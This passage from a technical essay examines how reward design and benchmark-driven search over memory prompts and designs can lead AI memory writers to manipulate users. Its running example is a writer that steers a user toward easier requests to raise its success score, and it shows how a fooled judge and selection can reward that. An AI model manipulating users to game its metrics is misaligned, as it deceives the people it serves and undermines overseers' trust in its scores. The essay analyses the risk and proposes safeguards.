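A small share of step-by-step scores helped, but a large share hurt, especially with long texts. The benefit is less certain than the harm because more than half of it comes from the 400-document test. A 20 percent share raised the average by about four points, or about two without that test.

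No run used a weight of zero on the final answer, though the trend suggests it would do badly. A bad result would be evidence only against this particular local score, which ignores every fact that doesn't contain the answer's words, even though the questions require the reader to combine facts. A score based on marked evidence or on a complete target store might do much better.

### Mixing the two

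Most of these systems combine local and outcome scores, which makes sense if accuracy is the only aim. Local scores give feedback on each write, and results from later answers help correct errors in how those scores estimate what matters. But giving any weight to later results keeps the long reward span, and whether the writer then learns to steer depends on the judge.

For example, let the reward be 80 percent outcome and 20 percent judge, and suppose the judge gives the faithful entry 0.9. If it recognises the steering entry and gives it 0.2, the totals are

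- faithful: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42
- steering: 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36

and training favours the faithful entry. If the steering entry fools the judge and also gets 0.9, its total is 0.50, and training favours it. With equal scores from the judge, the steering entry wins at any weight on the outcome above zero. A purely local score would leave the two tied.

Han and colleagues' method of combining the scores does not protect against manipulation. Their rubric can only add credit in a successful attempt, so a steering entry that leads to success keeps its full ordinary credit however badly the rubric rates it. This design protects training from a bad rubric. To guard against manipulation as well, a developer would have to let a judge veto writes and use later answers only to adjust the credit for writes the judge had approved. The long reward span would still apply to every approved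 entry.

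## Choosing memory prompts and designs by benchmark results

A developer can improve a memory system without changing any model's weights by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. The versions may differ in the prompt that tells the writer what to save, the fields each entry must have, or the rule for retrieving entries. People do this by hand when they edit a prompt, rerun a benchmark and keep the edit if the score rises. A program can run the same search, using a language model to propose the edits.

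Choosing memory prompts and designs by benchmark results also rewards memory writes for their later usefulness, because the benchmark's questions come after the writes. This is true even if the memory writer was trained only on local scores.

### One search loop, step by step

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfMem*, let a language model revise its own memory strategy. Their system keeps the whole conversation in a read-only database. The writer searches this database and keeps notes in a separate workspace. When a question comes, the reader gets the notes and passages from the original conversation, with instructions in its prompt to trust the passages if the two conflict.

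The strategy is a text of at most 4,500 characters on how to handle memory. The search goes as follows:

1. The model proposes a strategy.
2. The writer follows it on the training conversations, and the reader answers questions about them.
3. A program summarises the run: the overall score, the cost, and statistics on how the writer used its tools.
4. The model reads the summary and rewrites the strategy. It doesn't see the questions or which answers were wrong.
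5. The next round starts with the new strategy.

Yang and colleagues searched for a memory strategy using nine conversations from the BEAM benchmark, each about 100,000 tokens long, and tested on eleven others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the default strategy scored 0.472 on the test conversations and the final strategy scored 0.497. They also report 0.510 for the best strategy found during the search, but luck probably inflates that figure because they chose the strategy by its test score.

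Even the gain of 0.025 is uncertain. BEAM has an average of 20 questions per conversation, so the test used about 220. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the earlier formula gives a standard error of 0.038 for the difference, which is larger than the gain. Asking both strategies the same questions reduces this error somewhat.

Most of SelfMem's lead over other systems seems to come from its human-made design. In the main results of *SelfMem* (2026), plain retrieval scored 0.339 on all the conversations of this length, well below even the default strategy's 0.472 on the test conversations. But plain retrieval was not a very strong baseline, because it gave the reader only five turns of conversation per question.

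The search produced a surprising strategy for a memory system: the writer should save stable preferences, constraints and procedures, reject names and quantities, and usually keep no more than one or two entries. A writer following it might save nothing about Buddy and Scout. That does little harm in SelfMem, where the reader can still find both dogs in the transcript, but a product that deletes old transcripts would lose the details about them. A search adapts the strategy to everything in the test setup, including parts that the product may not share.

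### Searching over whole designs

Two other systems search over program code, so they can change how memory works as well as what the prompt says. *MemEvolve* (2025), from OPPO and a university laboratory, divides a memory system into four parts, which encode, store, retrieve and manage entries. For each design, an inner loop runs an agent on 60 tasks, starting from an empty store. An outer loop ranks the designs by success, cost and speed, and keeps one. A language model then checks the records of that design's runs for faults, such as failed retrievals, and writes three new versions. The search runs for three rounds.

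*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) introduces ALMA, which develops memory designs starting from an empty template. At each step, GPT-5 analyzes up to five earlier designs and their results, then programs new ones. ALMA scores each design by filling its memory from one set of tasks and measuring success on another. It keeps every design in an archive and builds on earlier ones, giving priority to those that scored well but have rarely been used. After 11 steps, it had 43 designs.

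The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in the final tests. The third column shows the best of seven human designs for MemEvolve and the best of four for ALMA.

| Test | No memory | Best human design | Design from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemEvolve, GAIA | 69.1 | 69.7 | 73.3 |
| MemEvolve, xBench | 69.0 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| MemEvolve, WebWalkerQA | 71.2 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| ALMA, four text games, GPT-5-nano | 6.1 | 8.6 | 12.3 |
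| ALMA, four text games, GPT-5-mini | 41.1 | 48.6 | 53.9 |

MemEvolve's gains are more impressive because its search developed the memory design on a different benchmark, TaskCraft, but they are still small in absolute terms. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, the agent solved seven more of the 165 tasks with this design than with no memory, and the average time per task rose from 505 to 693 seconds.

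ALMA's designs also worked with a stronger model than the one used in the search. They stored information suited to each game, such as room layouts when the agent had to find objects and general strategies when it had to solve puzzles. But on Baba Is AI, a human-made design beat ALMA's by 38.0 to 33.3 percent with GPT-5-mini.

Xiong and colleagues also tried a greedy search, which always built on the best design so far. With GPT-5-mini, the best design it found solved 77.1 percent of household tasks, compared with 87.1 percent for the archive method. They conclude that mediocre designs can lead to better ones. This is plausible, but they compared one search with only one other, on a single benchmark.

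### What the benchmarks measure

A search over memory prompts and designs can only improve what its benchmark measures. Xu and colleagues, who built MemGym, compared the lengths and formats of the main memory benchmarks. The table adds BEAM to their comparison.

| Benchmark | Material | History in tokens | Reacts to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Long-term dialogue | 9,000 | No |
| AMA-Bench | Records of agents' work | 57,000 | No |
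| LongMemEval | Long-term dialogue | 115,000 | No |
| MemoryAgentBench | Dialogue given turn by turn | 100,000–300,000 | No |
| MemoryBench | Dialogue with feedback | 30,000–380,000 | No |
| BEAM | Long conversations | 100,000–1,000,000 | No |
| AMemGym | Personalised conversation | Adjustable | Yes |
| MemGym | Coding, web use, research, tool dialogue | Adjustable | Yes |

LongMemEval tests whether a system can recall facts, combine information from different sessions, reason about time, notice that a fact has changed, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. BEAM has similar questions, plus some about the order of events.

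LoCoMo's main weakness is that its dialogues are only 9,000 tokens long. A whole dialogue fits easily into a current model's input, so a system can do well without choosing what to keep. Scores such as BetaMem's 92 percent also leave little room to rank better systems. BEAM is harder, and SelfMem scores 0.504 on it at 100,000 tokens and 0.454 at a million. Scores from different papers are rarely comparable because the papers use different reader models, judges and selections of questions.

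Xu and colleagues criticise benchmarks that report only whether a task succeeded, since a failure may come from poor reasoning instead of poor memory. They run the same reasoning model with and without a memory system and report the difference. They also found that leading models without any memory scored 0.70 to 0.85 on their own research questions, using knowledge from pretraining. After a program replaced the real names and numbers with invented ones, scores without memory dropped almost to zero.

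A longer benchmark isn't necessarily a realistic test of separate sessions. *EvoMemBench* (2026) creates multi-session tests by having a language model rewrite existing tool-use examples, splitting one turn that needs several actions into several turns. This tests whether information survives the split, but not whether it helps when real users return with needs that nobody planned.

### Selection has its own reward span

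Suppose a developer trains several copies of a writer using only a local score, and the copies develop different habits by chance. One copy keeps an up-to-date record of the forms Andrew has filed, which raises success by 0.10 in every later session. Another saves notes that encourage him to bring simple requests. As in the earlier example, these notes change success by −0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 in the next three sessions, but here the gain stays at 0.30 in every session after that. The local judge gives both habits the same score.

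The developer then runs each copy with a simulated user who reacts, and keeps the one with the best total:

| Sessions in the test | Record of forms | Simple requests |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Two | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ten | 1.00 | 2.50 |

A ten-session test selects the copy of the memory writer that steers Andrew. No write was rewarded for its effect on a later session, so training had a reward span of zero, but the whole procedure, including the test, has a span of ten. The selected writer doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can be selected for a habit that scores well on the test.

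A search can only choose among the habits its candidates have. A judge that recognises steering makes candidates that steer rarer, but a wide search may still find one. If 1 percent of proposed prompts lead to steering, a set of 64 has about a 47 percent chance of containing at least one.

In the searches described above, a note can also affect the score long after it is written. In MemEvolve, a note from the first task can contribute to success on the sixtieth, and in SelfMem, a note from the start of a conversation can help answer every question at the end. But the developers fixed those tasks and questions in advance, so notes cannot change them. Selection can reward a memory prompt or design for changing what users request only if the test includes users who react to the system, as when a company compares two memory prompts by how satisfied its customers are after three months.

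### An early experiment with an outer loop

Before language models kept notes, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that selection can undo a myopic objective. They designed what they call a unit test, a task so simple that it shows whether a learner gives up present reward for later reward. At each step the learner cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on its own previous action:

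| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ and lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore gets −½ per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained learners with a discount factor of 0, so they should defect, and on their own they almost always did.

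The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, learners often cooperated most of the time. A large population is more likely to contain a rare learner that cooperates, and short intervals give the loop more chances to copy it.

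This happened even when the loop compared learners after every step, using only that step's reward. For example, if five learners all cooperate, each earns 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns ½ and the loop copies it. Two steps later, both defectors earn −½ because they defected on the previous step. They then rank below the cooperators, so the loop replaces them. A single step's reward can therefore still reflect the learner's earlier behaviour, as with the running averages in MemCon.

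Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect without any outer loop. A simple value-learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0 ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only when they specially chose its starting conditions. From other starting conditions, it always learned to defect.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its sacrifice. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, though it remained as high as 20 percent with ten learners compared at every step.

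In a more complex simulation, a system recommended news articles to users whose interests changed with what they saw. Adding the outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but also made users' interests shift faster and further. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the groups of users become less alike, so that what works for one group no longer works for another.

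Context swapping has a more basic drawback for memory. After every session, the developer would move each version of the writer to a different user, so that another version inherited its notes. This would remove any advantage a version could gain in the comparison by steering Andrew, but also any advantage from keeping good records for him.

### How much a choice can convey

Information theory gives a rough measure of how strongly a search can shape a system. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one of 64 candidates conveys at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, no matter how many questions the benchmark contains.

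Training on rewards can convey far more information. With eight rollouts per question, each graded right or wrong, the rewards for one question carry up to 8 bits. One pass through Memory-R1's 152 training questions could therefore carry up to 1,216 bits, although much of this would be noise or repetition.

This suggests that selection alone can't build a complicated scheme for manipulating users out of random variations. It can still pick out a scheme that one of the candidates already contains, since six bits are enough to choose the one steering prompt in a set of 64. If a capable language model writes the candidates, the complicated scheme may come from the model.

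### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose all 64 candidates are equally good and each would answer 60 percent of questions correctly in the long run. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the standard error of a candidate's score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500) = 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 64 independent, normally distributed values lies about 2.3 standard deviations above their mean on average, so the best candidate will score about 65 percent. The developer sees an improvement of five points where none exists.

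The figure is lower if the candidates tend to get the same questions right. If all of them give the same result on half the questions and vary independently on the other 250, the winner's lead is about 3.6 points.

Selection can still be worthwhile. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of two points, the winner will score about seven points above average, and a little over three of those points will reflect higher true accuracy.

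Small tests make the problem worse, and developers tend to use them when tasks are long and expensive to run. At the $2.10 per software repair that Xu and colleagues measured, testing 64 candidates on 100 repairs each would cost about $13,400, and the best-scoring of 64 equal candidates would still seem 11 points better than it is. Choosing among just three designs, as MemEvolve does in each round, is also noisy. If three equal designs each have a true success rate of 70 percent and are tested on 60 tasks with independent results, the best-scoring one looks five points better than it is. MemEvolve's results on other benchmarks don't have this bias, because the search didn't use those benchmarks to choose the design.

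### Rewriting prompts from failures

Each test is more useful for improving a prompt if it records what went wrong as well as a score such as 0.60. For example, a record showing that the writer deleted the fact about Buddy whenever it added the one about Scout suggests a rule to keep both facts unless the user says that one has changed. MemEvolve and ALMA both pass records of past runs to the model that writes the next version.

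The 6-bit limit doesn't apply to this kind of search. A classic estimate puts English text at roughly one bit per character, so a strategy of 4,500 characters could hold a few thousand bits. Much of that would be general knowledge from the model that wrote the strategy, but some could come from the failures the model read about.

Some of that information may be about the benchmark itself. A model that sees the failed questions could write "Andrew has two dogs" into the prompt, or a subtler hint such as "always record dates of adoption". SelfMem limits this by giving the model only overall scores and tool statistics, and forbidding it to put facts from the benchmark into the strategy. The search learns more slowly as a result, but its score is more trustworthy.

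### Checking the winner

Developers usually guard against luck with a held-out test, which uses conversations that were not part of the search. In the example with 64 equal candidates, the winner's score would fall from 65 to about 60 percent on new questions. The developer should test only the final choice this way, because picking the best of several finalists on the held-out set is another round of selection. For this reason, 0.497 is a better estimate for SelfMem than 0.510.

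A held-out test needs many questions to confirm a small gain. By the earlier formula, the test needs about 4,800 questions for a true improvement of two points to equal two standard errors, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions.

A held-out test doesn't protect against steering, because a prompt that leads Andrew to bring easier requests will probably work on new users too and pass the test. Developers have to check separately whether users' requests change, and they can compare the winning version's results over one session and over ten. A version that wins only in the longer test may just keep better records, but its entries are worth checking for steering.

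People can also read the winning prompt, where an instruction to encourage short requests would be easy to spot. Xiong and colleagues had people inspect ALMA's designs for harmful content, such as text planted to redirect the agent, and ran the code in an isolated environment. Reading is less reliable when a harmful prompt sounds harmless. For example, "save whatever makes future conversations go smoothly" could lead a writer to save that Andrew dislikes being corrected. The reviewer should also read a sample of the entries the prompt produces.

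A developer who wants to keep the whole procedure myopic has to choose between versions by local scores too, and so can't learn which version helps most over ten sessions. A less strict option is to audit each version's entries and reject any version that fails before looking at its benchmark score. The search can still favour steering that the auditors miss, and this becomes more likely as the developer tries more versions.
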